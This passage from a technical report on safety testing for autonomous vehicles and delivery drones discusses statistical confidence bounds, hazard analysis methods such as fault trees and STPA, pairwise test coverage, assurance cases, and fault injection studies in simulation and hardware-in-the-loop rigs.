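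Real flights can also overlap in what they test. Suppose a team induces 60 lost links over six days, ten a day, and the outcome depends entirely on the weather that day. The team then has only six independent trials, and the bound is 39% instead of 5%. The correct bound will usually lie between these figures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider independence an approximation at best for software that makes many decisions a second, because each decision affects the situation in which the next one arises.

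The bound also holds only if the induced fault behaves like the real one. Switching off the depot's transmitter cuts the link completely, but a drone that flies behind a tower block may lose and regain its link several times a minute. The drone and its software must stay the same throughout the series, and testers have to count every trial, including failures they might attribute to something else, such as a flat battery.

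Someone also has to judge what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If it intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe stop does not show that stopping was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the missing outcome from recorded data, and the result depends on the model they use.

Salako and Muhammad also show that when logs record failures but not their type, even assessors who try to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims. In the lost-link trials, the log of a failed trial should therefore record whether the drone turned back while its link was fine or flew on without a link.

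### Finding the conditions worth testing

Testers induce only the faults on their list. Engineers can draw up this list using several methods, each of which would reveal different things about a lost link.

Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the parts. Engineers list each part, the ways it can fail, how each failure would affect the whole system and how anyone would notice it. For the radio link, the list might include a dead radio on the drone, a cracked aerial that shortens its range, a power cut at the depot and a bug that keeps replaying the last message.

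The dead radio is easy to detect, but the cracked aerial works normally on the pad and cuts out only towards the end of the outward flight. The power cut breaks the link to every drone at once. With the replayed message, the computer keeps receiving what looks like normal traffic, so the timer that should detect a lost link never runs out. A test team that only switches off the transmitter during one drone's flight would miss the other three faults.

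This method mostly considers one failure at a time. A fault tree handles combinations by starting from an outcome, such as a crash after a lost link, and working down to the events that could produce it. The branches join at "and" gates, where every event below must happen, or "or" gates, where any one of them is enough.

For a ten-minute flight, the chance of a lost link is about 1 in 3,000. Suppose the aircraft then crashes if the timer fails to order a return (1 in 1,000), or if the return fails (1 in 50) and the emergency landing also fails (1 in 10). The chance of a crash after a lost link is 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.003. Multiplying this by the chance of a lost link gives about one crash in a million flights.

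The multiplication is valid only if the return and the landing fail independently. If both depend on the same lidar for height, and the landing fails whenever the return does, the chance of a crash rises to 7 in a million. The tree therefore shows the need to test a lost link together with a faulty lidar, a combination that is easy to overlook. Butler and Finelli raise a similar problem with backup software. They argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

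System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the way a system is controlled. The Department of Defense guidebook sets out its four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each unsafe command might come about. There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "return to the depot" after a lost link, they might look like this:

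| Problem with the command | On the delivery flight |
|---|---|
| Missing | Old messages keep arriving, so the drone flies on |
| Given when it is unsafe | A crane has swung across the route home |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone tilts towards home just as it releases the parcel |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The link returns for a second, and the drone abandons its return |

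STPA can also find dangers that arise when every part is working. Suppose the depot restarts its radio mast for routine maintenance and 20 drones lose their links at the same time. Each drone waits the correct time, climbs to the same return height and heads for the same pad, where some of them collide. The radios, timers and autopilots all worked as designed. A parts list would probably not reveal this danger, and a fault tree would include it only if somebody had already thought of the collision.

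The guidebook summarises a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included unclear handovers between the human and the autonomy, and inadequate protection against the aircraft leaving its safe flight limits.

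This is good evidence that the earlier processes had left gaps, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular, since a fresh team of experts using another method might also have found many of the issues. According to the guidebook, results vary with the analysts' skill. Analysts can use STPA to add a line to the loss table, but they need another source for the numbers because STPA doesn't directly produce probabilities.

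### 576 cases or 96

Suppose these analyses produce 12 faults, and the testers want to try each one in 6 phases of flight and 8 environments, such as heavy rain or a strong crosswind. That makes 12 × 6 × 8 = 576 cases with a single fault. Twelve faults form 66 pairs, so there are 66 × 6 × 8 = 3,168 cases with two faults at once. Running 59 trials of each single-fault case would take 33,984 flights.

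Real systems have many more factors than these. The Department of Defense guidebook lists temperature, sun angle, vegetation, wildlife and dozens of others, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Just 15 factors with four values each make more than a billion combinations.

Pairwise coverage is a common way to reduce the number of tests. Testers choose a set of cases that includes every pair of values from any two factors at least once. There are 12 × 8 = 96 pairings of a fault with an environment, so the drone needs at least 96 tests.

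In this example, 96 trials are also enough. The testers number the faults from 0 to 11, the environments from 0 to 7 and the phases from 0 to 5. They run each fault once in each environment, and choose the phase by adding the fault and environment numbers and taking the remainder after division by 6. For example, as the environment number rises from 0 to 7, they run fault 0 in phases 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0 and 1, which covers all six phases. Each environment is also paired with every phase twice.

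The testers give up coverage of most triples of fault, phase and environment. If the tests include a lost link in a strong crosswind only during cruise, the testers will not find out that the drone drifts into a wall when the same thing happens while it hovers over the garden. If a failure requires one particular triple, the chance that the 96 tests include it is one in six.

The set also contains no double faults. Testing every pair of faults in every environment, with the phases rotated in the same way, would take 66 × 8 = 528 tests. The set doesn't cover timing within a phase either, such as whether a link drops half a second before or after the parcel is released.

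Passing all 96 tests does not give a recovery probability either, because the testers did not choose cases in proportion to how often they occur in service. A single run can also miss an intermittent problem. If the drone fails in a certain combination one time in five, it has an 80% chance of passing that test. Pairwise sets are better for finding weak spots in simulation with few runs. Testers can then save the long series of repeated trials for the conditions that contribute most to the loss rate.

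### Can anyone sample the decisions?

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from IDA, make a more basic objection. An autonomous system's next action can depend on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the courses of action it has worked out for itself. Nobody can test all the combinations, and they argue that the usual remedy, testing a random sample, fails because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, even without an enemy trying to exploit the system. They add that small changes in the inputs can produce large changes in behaviour, so testers can't safely infer how the system will behave in cases that fall between those they have tried.

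Fifty-nine random draws give the same 5% bound whether there are 576 possible situations or a trillion. The bigger problem is that the distribution of situations in service is unknown, so the bound may not hold there. Suppose the drone always recovers from a lost link in the open but crashes half the time when it is behind a tower block. If 2% of the trials take place behind the block, the drone fails 1% of all trials on average and has a 55% chance of passing all 59. But if 40% of the lost links in service happen there, it will crash after about one in five lost links.

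Testers can at least measure how far their tests differ from service. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, sort situations into categories and compare each category's share of the tests, sₖ, with its share in service, pₖ. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |sₖ − pₖ|

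In the tower-block example, D is 0.38. If the drone behaves the same way within each category in tests and in service, its failure rate in service can exceed the rate in tests by at most D. Because the shares in service come from limited data, the method gives D as a range, and a wide range means more data would help. The method only partly answers the IDA paper, because it works only for categories that somebody has defined (32 in the worked example). A category called "urban" would hide the tower block completely.

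*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a way to certify a driving skill across the full range of conditions. Each test that a car passes counts as evidence for similar situations, within a radius equal to the inverse of the test's risk, so passing a dangerous case covers a smaller area than passing an easy one. A car that passes every test receives a certificate at a stated level of confidence. However, passing a test is evidence about nearby situations only if behaviour changes smoothly between them, which Sparrow and colleagues doubt.

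According to Sparrow and colleagues, ordinary test methods still work for simple functions such as anti-lock brakes, which have few inputs. For more complex functions, they want instruments that record what the system perceived and why it chose an action, along with tools that search for problem areas. Automated searches for failures and for the limits of safe operation can find problems much faster than random sampling. But because these searches deliberately target problems, they cannot show how often problems will occur in service.

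They also recommend building an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Sparrow and colleagues cite weapons that contain explosives as a precedent. The US military fields these weapons after analyses have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million or one in ten million. No feasible number of tests could demonstrate a chance that low.

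For the drone, the main claim might be that it recovers from at least 95% of lost links. Engineers would divide this into smaller claims and support each with its own evidence. They could use bench tests to check that the computer detects every kind of lost link on the list, a survey to check that the route home is clear, calculations to check that the battery can cover the route, and flight trials to check that the drone can land. They would also write down possible objections, such as that a crane may have arrived after the survey, and answer each one.

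An assurance case lets a critic see which claim to attack, but the doubts about individual claims add up. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%, and for many claims the 5% is itself a judgement. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to assess. An assurance case also depends on the quality of the hazard analyses behind it, because it can't answer an objection that nobody raised.

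### Licences that widen with evidence

Another response is to approve a system only for limited use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but developers cannot justify large-scale use until they know how safe it is. A limited licence lets developers gather evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk.

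*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA paper, compares the approach to the training of hospital doctors. The system learns all its skills, but at first its operators use only the least risky one, under supervision. Meanwhile, it records what it would have done with the riskier ones. It gains more freedom as it demonstrates competence. A delivery drone might start by flying over farmland and recording where it would have landed in a town.

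Aviation already works somewhat like this, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights, while an aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. But approval initially requires confidence only in the first six months of service by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they count as evidence for the next six months, when more aircraft will be flying.

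For a common condition such as a lost link, the drone's numbers are encouraging. Ten drones that each fly 100 hours a month will have about two lost links a month in total. If q is 5%, the upper bound after 59 successful trials, the operator should lose a drone this way about once in ten months. With 1,000 drones, it would lose ten a month. A year with the small fleet should add about 24 lost links to the record, and if the drones recover from all of them, the bound falls from 5% to 3.5%.

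The operator learns very little about rare conditions in the same year. The small fleet would have roughly one motor failure in 12,000 hours. An authority that widened the licence based on flight hours alone could therefore approve a much larger fleet with almost no new evidence about motor failures, so each expansion also needs tests with induced failures.

### After a software update

All these figures apply to only one version of the software. The two drones that cut their motors over Oregon did so after an update had affected their altitude readings. If the count restarts with every update, a small fleet that updates monthly will never have more than about two natural lost links on its current version, and its bound will stay near 78% however many years it flies.

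Keeping some credit for the old record seems reasonable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much to keep for a car whose software stays the same while its surroundings change from winter to summer. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving helped less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

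They leave software updates to future work. Updates are probably the harder case, because weather records can support the belief that summer is safer, but the tests are themselves meant to check a developer's belief that new code is no worse than the old.

Developers can reduce retesting by separating safety-critical code from the rest. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends full tests for changes to the critical code and smaller tests for other changes. A new layout for the depot's screens should then need little retesting, while a change to the software that estimates the drone's position could affect almost every recovery. The guidebook also advises developers to include failure cases in the regression suite, the old tests they rerun after each change.

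The separation has to be real, though. In Desai and colleagues' simulations, drones crashed because the computer failed to run a sound backup program on time. An update that makes an unrelated program take up too much processor time could have the same effect.

Systems need retesting even when mathematical proofs support them. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) warns that any change to a system can invalidate the proofs about it unless engineers redo them. Systems that keep learning in service change without an update, so they need periodic retests as well as predictions of how their behaviour will develop. Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation on a schedule and in response to events, because a change in the surroundings can also make old results obsolete.

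After engineers find and fix the cause of a failed trial, it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start a new series of 59, even though starting over looks stricter. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright (1997) that shows this.

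With the simple bound used here, the answer depends on when the failure occurs. One failure is acceptable in 93 trials, so if the tenth trial fails, the team needs 83 more trials if it counts the full record, or 59 if it starts over. If the failure comes on the fiftieth trial, counting the full record requires only 43 more, while starting over still requires 59. A cautious team would run whichever series is longer.

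Fixes usually help, and reliability growth models try to account for them by projecting the trend in failures from one version to the next. Zhao and colleagues applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, using the times when human drivers took over. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because failures would be so rare by then.

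## Fault injection in simulation and in the laboratory

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault, or its effect, to see how the system responds. It costs least in a simulator, where testers can freeze the delivery drone's satellite receiver thousands of times without losing a drone, and repeat any run to find out what went wrong. A laboratory rig adds some real hardware. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer runs against a simulated world, so the test includes the computer's actual delays and processor load.

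### From specification to verdict

The procedure hardly varies between vehicles:

1. Specify the fault by its type, place, onset, duration and severity.
2. Run the scenario without the fault and record it. This is the fault-free baseline, which many engineers call a "golden run".
3. Run the same scenario again and inject the fault when the onset condition occurs.
4. Compare the recordings.
5. Classify the outcome, reset the simulator and move on to the next fault.

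Tsai and Hariri, whose faults were in a car's mission commands, also wrote down the hazard they expected from each fault. With that addition, the specification for a frozen receiver might look like this:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Frozen position with fresh time stamps |
| Place | Messages from the main satellite receiver |
| Onset | In cruise, 150 metres before the left turn |
| Duration | Until landing |
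| Severity | One receiver of two |
| Expected hazard | The drone misses the turn and crosses the airfield fence |

The fault starts at a set place on the route rather than a set time, because the wind affects how far the drone has flown by any given time. In a headwind of 5 metres a second, a drone that normally reaches this point after 200 seconds would still be a kilometre short of it. The duration also matters, because if the freeze ended after ten seconds of cruising, the reported position would jump forward by 300 metres, and the computer might reject the receiver just as the receiver recovered.

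Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, show that the timing of a command can determine whether a drone obeys it. They tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that runs on PX4 drones. Their software waited until the simulated drone was in a chosen state, started a timer and then issued a command. When an operator tried to take control during take-off, the drone ignored the command in all 20 runs with a delay of up to one second. It ignored 65% of the commands that came after one to five seconds, and none of those that came later. The autopilot begins take-off in one mode and then switches to another, and the development team had not known that it reliably accepted the operator's command only after the switch.

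If the scenario contains any randomness, comparing the recordings requires more than one baseline run. If gusts alone push the drone up to 3 metres off its route, a 2-metre deviation after a fault doesn't show that the fault had any effect. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran each of their driving scenarios 50 times without faults. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. None of the fault-free runs was hazardous by this definition.

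For the last step, Chambers and colleagues sorted their runs into passes, failures and invalid tests, in which the planned conditions never arose. The recovery probability must exclude invalid runs. Suppose the drone had already turned before the freeze in 40 of 100 runs, and it recovered in 48 of the other 60. Its recovery probability is 0.80, but counting the invalid runs as successes would raise it to 0.88. It also helps to count separately the runs in which the fault had no effect, as when a receiver freezes during a steady hover, since the drone survived those without detecting anything.

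The sorting rules can be wrong. Three of the eleven kinds of apparent failure in the drone tests were false alarms, because the rules did not account for PX4 reporting one kind of hover under another mode's name.

### Where to inject the fault

| Point of injection | What it represents | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | A cracked lens, dead pixels, a weak laser | The physical process inside the sensor |
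| Output of perception | A missed pedestrian, a phantom car | Whether the perception software would really make this mistake |
| Messages between modules | Late, lost or corrupted data | The sender's own state, which stays healthy |
| Actuator commands | A wrong throttle or steering command | All the software upstream, and the mechanics of a broken actuator |
| Processor or memory bits | Radiation or electrical noise that flips a bit | Protection in the circuits below that level |

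Where testers inject a fault can decide the result. If they freeze the messages from one receiver, the flight computer can compare them with messages from the spare. If they freeze the computer's final position estimate instead, they bypass that comparison, and the drone may fly into the fence every time even though its protection against receiver faults works.

Injecting faults into the messages between modules is convenient because the rest of the software needs no changes. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes an injector for the software of an autonomous racing car. It diverts each module's messages to a renamed channel and republishes them on the original one, either unchanged or with a fault added.

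Flipping bits is closer to the physical cause of hardware faults, but most flips don't affect the driving. In 2,400 simulated motorway runs, Jha and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of a graphics processor's instructions while it ran Nvidia's driving software. Only 1.9% of the faults changed the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering, and none of those led to a hazard. The software recalculated everything many times a second, so a value based on new sensor data usually replaced a wrong one before it could do harm. Smoothing the commands and combining data from several sensors also helped.

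With no hazards in 2,400 runs, the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is about 0.12% per bit flip, at least in those three scenarios. But 7.35% of the faults, or about 176 runs, made the driving software crash or hang. These runs matter most for contingency management, but Jha and colleagues expected a backup system to handle them and did not test one.

Fault-injection tools developed quickly. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool first presented in 2018 that could alter a simulated car's camera images, corrupt its control commands, delay its messages and add noise to the weights of its neural network. Its measures included traffic violations per kilometre and the time from a fault to the first violation, which estimates how long the car has to recover. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a successor called Kayotee could also flip bits in the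 processors and track how errors spread or died out. The next tool, DriveFI, added a way to choose which faults to inject.

### Searching for the dangerous faults

DriveFI is the tool behind the bit-flip experiments. Its search uses a safety margin:

δ = d(safe) − d(stop)

Here d(safe) is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d(stop) is its stopping distance. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one simulated example, a car travelling at 33.5 metres a second had a margin of 20 metres, which fell to 2 metres when another driver changed lanes in front of it. At that moment, DriveFI raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time. A fault injected at a random time would probably have missed that moment.

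To find such moments, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the car's perception, commands and motion influence one another. It predicts the margin after a fault without simulating the whole drive. They listed 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. The network picked out 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of those caused hazards when injected. All 460 were tied to 68 of the 7,200 moments in the drives.

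Several weeks of random injection, totaling 5,000 experiments, found no hazards. This comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because the two sets of faults were evidently different. At least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults were hazardous, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have hit about 23. Many of the random experiments were bit flips, which rarely reached the controls. The 82% hit rate is better evidence for the method.

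A genetic algorithm can search for damaging faults without a model of the vehicle's internal workings. It keeps the most damaging test cases from each round, then combines and alters them to make the next. Hickey and Vlahopoulos used one at the University of Michigan in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (2026), working with an Army-related simulator. A simulated vehicle running military autonomy software followed a leader along a set path. The algorithm chose when to block the vehicle's satellite positioning, shift its reported position or make that position drift, by how much and for how long. Each run received a severity score relative to the fault-free baseline, so a barely completed mission counted as worse than a clean one. The algorithm also favoured variety because it might otherwise keep finding the same failure.

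It found many more failure conditions than random injection did, including large gaps in the convoy and drifting off the path. An offset of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres a second was enough to cause a failure. On the delivery drone, that error would take 39 seconds to reach PX4's default 5-metre threshold for disagreement between receivers, and the alarm would come 2 seconds later. Testing only large, sudden errors would cover only the cases that are easy to detect.

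Another approach starts from a crash inside the software and works outwards. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (2020), Katz, Zizyte and colleagues fed exceptional values, such as −1 or "not a number", to a single software module. Testing one module is much faster than running the whole robot. Once the module crashed, they reduced the thousands of messages it had received to the few that caused the crash and worked out a rule for which values triggered it. They then looked for inputs from outside the robot that could produce those values.

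On a Husky, a four-wheeled rover, Katz and colleagues reduced the recording to one map message. The navigation module crashed if the product of two numbers in that message was negative or very large. Working back from this condition, they found that a set of ordinary destinations near the lower edge of the map triggered the crash. Random testing from outside would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting that region. The example is partly a demonstration, though, because they had changed the software to use the map message. The original robot ignores the message, so nobody could trigger this crash on it from outside.

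### Tests written by language models

Writing the specifications takes engineers a lot of time, so two groups have tried using language models for part of the work. Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, gave several models a car's written safety requirements and asked which sensors to break to test each requirement. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 97.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen sensors. The score measures agreement with a prepared set of answers, which might not be the most dangerous faults. Engineers still chose when to inject the faults.

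The result depended on when the fault was injected in tests on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects a real engine controller to a simulated car. With the accelerator pedal signal delayed, the controller tolerated the fault for the first 120 seconds of the drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed strayed so far from the baseline that it violated the safety requirements. The controller would have passed if the same fault had been tested only in the early part of the drive.

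In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) had a language model write whole driving scenarios with the effect of a fault built in. They trained it on 600 pairings of a scenario with a fault and tested it on 200 others. About 55% of the generated programs for their main driving system compiled and ran to the end before this training, and about 89% did afterwards. They estimate that the time to prepare the tests for one type of fault falls from 12 hours to 10 minutes. A campaign of 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs themselves take 200 hours on the rig.

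Scenarios qualified as training examples only if they showed a visible loss of safety or performance. If a fault had no visible effect, the feedback to the model could include a request for a more severe one. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the generated tests unsuitable for estimating the probability of recovery, because it filters out faults the car would have tolerated.

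### Sensor faults

Sensor faults have received most of the attention. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of runs in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They injected faults into a simulated car's perception output and called the resulting false perceptions hallucinations. The car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other vehicles. They ran the scenario 8,695 times with ordinary sensor error as a baseline, and 9,661 times with the fault injector on. About 1% of the baseline runs ended in a collision.

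| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vehicle missed | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

These averages combine very different results. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. When the injector hid or imitated the third vehicle in the stream, collisions were rarer than in the baseline. These results probably reflect the layout of one junction, where traffic came from the left at set intervals, so the ranking of the faults may not hold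 at other junctions.

With the injector on, the test vehicle also passed closer to other vehicles, by an average of 1.6 metres from a baseline of 8.6 metres. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the hallucinations, but the design of their experiment makes that hard to accept. For lasting faults, the software decided once at the start of each run whether the fault would occur, using one of five probabilities between 1% and 50%. Each probability was used equally often, so only about 18% of those runs contained a fault. Even if the closest distance had been zero in every run with a fault, the average would have fallen by 1.57 metres, which is less than the reported fall of 1.73 metres.

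Something else must therefore have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5% but were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Running the baseline with the injector installed but idle would guard against this kind of problem.

The effect of a sensor fault also depends on the task. Yuan and Kurdahi report hardware-in-the-loop tests in which a driving system ran on a small onboard computer and lost some of its camera frames. With 1% of the frames missing, the car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres, but with 10% missing it completed only 55%. In the much easier task of following another vehicle, success fell only from 99.6% to 94%. Tests that dropped frames only during following would have made the fault look nearly harmless.

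Possenti and colleagues found that studies of cameras and lidars focus heavily on bad weather and give much less coverage to internal damage, calibration errors and faults in a sensor's own software. Radar has been studied least. Their toolkit partly fills these gaps with 41 fault routines for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars, each with four levels of severity. The faults can occur in bursts, and every frame is labelled with the fault and its severity, so a developer can check whether a detector raised the alarm at the right moment.

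The toolkit was demonstrated on recorded drives. Recordings are good for testing fault detection, but the car in a recording follows the same path whatever the software decides. Measuring recovery requires a simulation in which the vehicle's response changes what happens next.

### Actuators and communication

Far fewer of these studies deal with actuators. Abboush and colleagues used 134 safety requirements, 97 for sensors and 37 for actuators, and had the language models generate test cases only for the sensor requirements. They list eight fault types for sensors and three for actuators (stuck, delayed or lost signals).

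Jha and colleagues corrupted the commands to a simulated car's actuators. When they held the steering command at its maximum for 10 to 100 frames, 46% of the time the car driven by Baidu's Apollo software ended up closer to an obstacle or further from the lane centre than in any baseline run. For the throttle, the figure was 7%. In one experiment with Nvidia's software, the car sped up during 30 frames of false throttle commands, and the software then braked until it had undone the effect.

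A broken actuator would be harder to handle than the faults in those experiments, where the brakes worked and the throttle responded normally again as soon as the injection stopped. If one of the delivery drone's motors loses half its thrust, every later command has a different effect, and the software has to work out how much control it still has. To test this in simulation, engineers have to put the fault into the equations of motion, because corrupting the command to a healthy motor for a second or two leaves out most of the problem.

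The studies reviewed here test communication faults mainly as delays inside the vehicle. In the AVFI experiments, Jha and colleagues delayed a neural network's driving commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds, and traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly. Yuan and Kurdahi injected only sensor and computing faults. Abboush and colleagues leave other communication faults and control unit failures to future work.

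The radio link between a vehicle and its operator gets even less attention, although it matters a lot for drones. Chambers and colleagues describe how the two layers of a drone's software can each have its own timer for a lost link, with the mission software reacting after 20 seconds and the autopilot after 60. Their three sets of tests cover operator commands, emergency modes and boundary violations, but not a lost link. A suitable test would cut the link for slightly less and slightly more than each limit, and restore it just as one layer takes over from the other.

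Most of the work also concerns cars, but in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Siil (2021) built a simulation testbed for faults and attacks that affect a whole underwater vehicle with no human operator.

### Faults that occur together

Combinations of faults need their own tests because one fault can remove the protection against another. Abboush and colleagues delayed the engine-speed signal and froze the accelerator-pedal signal in the same drive. The car's speed was wrong between 170 and 300 seconds, apart from a partial recovery in the middle. The controller demanded high torque to compensate for the false readings, and the engine temperature then became unstable too. Abboush and colleagues tested no more than two simultaneous faults, which they describe as the limit under ISO 26262.

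To find out whether two faults make each other worse, testers need four sets of runs: one without faults, one with each fault alone and one with both. Suppose the delivery drone crashes in 1% of runs with a lost link and in 5% of runs with a faulty lidar. If the faults act independently, it should crash in about 6% of runs with both (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If it crashes in 30%, one fault is disabling the response to the other, perhaps because the emergency landing after a lost link uses the lidar to measure height.

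Possenti and colleagues list such combinations for sensors and include them in their toolkit. A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light. Because the crack helps cause the condensation, multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate how often they occur together. Fog alone shortens a lidar's range, but fog combined with an unsteady scanner creates moving blind spots.

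### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Injected faults rest on assumptions about how parts fail. A real receiver might freeze, jump and recover several times within a minute, while the injected fault is a single freeze. Simulations also leave things out. Jha and colleagues' model of a car's motion did not include skidding or hills, and Nascimento and colleagues produced perception data by adding error to the simulator's record of where everything was, instead of simulating a camera.

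Such shortcuts can make a system look worse or better than it is. Earlier studies that tested perception networks alone found that up to 20% of processor faults corrupted the networks' output, whereas 1.9% reached the controls in a complete driving system. A simulator that assumed perfect timing, on the other hand, would have hidden the crashes that Desai and colleagues traced to a late backup program.

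Some of the evidence for agreement is only suggestive. Hickey and Vlahopoulos write that their drift failures resemble behaviour seen in tests with satellite position errors. Yuan and Kurdahi found that the driving tasks ranked in the same order in their generated tests as in hand-built ones. With 10% of camera frames missing, for example, overtaking succeeded 62% of the time in the generated tests and 55% in the hand-built ones. Both sets of tests are artificial, however, and could differ from a real camera failure in the same way.

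After excluding the three false alarms, Chambers and colleagues had eight kinds of failure from simulation, and they tried to reproduce six of them on a real six-rotor drone running the same software. Four reappeared. With so few cases, the true share of simulated failures that can be reproduced on the real drone could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

The two failures that did not reappear in flight may still be real. The take-off problem occurred in 65% of the simulated runs with a medium delay, and a fault that occurs at that rate has a 35% chance of not appearing in a given flight. Because the team started from failures found in simulation, it also could not tell from its flights how many failures occur only in the air.

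Even a modest rate of agreement makes the simulated failures worth checking. The drone campaign ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, while the same number of ten-minute flights would take 1,860 hours. The campaign left the team with eight problems to investigate. The developers had found only one of them in 18 months of normal work on the same system, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. They did not see the campaign's results during that time, so the comparison is fair, although it covers a single system built by the same research group.

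A pass in simulation is weaker evidence, and so is a recovery probability based only on simulated runs. Testers can check that probability by repeating a small random sample of the runs on hardware. If the simulator gives a recovery probability of 0.95 but the real drone recovers in only 15 of 20 trials, the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic, because a drone with a 0.95 chance of recovering would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time.

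Some runs will be hard to repeat. Chambers and colleagues did not fly the case in which noisy satellite positions made the drone alternate between landing and take-off, because they could not easily control satellite signals outdoors. They also left out a failure to switch off the motors after landing, because landing in the required mode risked a crash. A hardware-in-the-loop rig could cover part of the satellite case by feeding noisy positions to the real flight computer, but it would not show how the airframe behaves.

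## Tests in weather, lighting and surroundings that change

Testers can freeze a satellite reading at any time, but they can't produce natural fog on demand. A change in the surroundings is also harder to score than a fault, because continuing is sometimes the right response, depending on where the new conditions fall relative to the system's operating domain.

### Inside the domain, near its edge and beyond it

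Suppose the delivery drone has approval to fly in rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour.

| Change | Example | Right behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within the domain | Showers of up to 2 mm an hour | Deliver as usual | Deliveries completed compared with dry flights, and needless returns |
| Gradual movement towards the edge | Rain starts at 1 mm an hour and gains 0.3 every minute | Turn back or land while the rain is still within the limit | Time left between reaching a safe state and crossing the limit |
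| Sudden exit | The drone flies into a downpour | Notice, then leave the rain or land | Detection delay and recovery probability, as for a fault |

In the gradual case, a test that only checks whether the drone turned back at the limit of 2.5 millimetres would pass a drone that left too late. The rain in the table reaches that limit after five minutes, and a drone hovering over the garden needs nearly four and a half minutes to fly the eight kilometres home. It therefore has to leave within about the first half minute, when the rain has barely strengthened. If it waits for the limit, it will spend the whole flight home outside its domain.

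Testers also need runs on both sides of the limit, to catch needless returns as well as missed exits.

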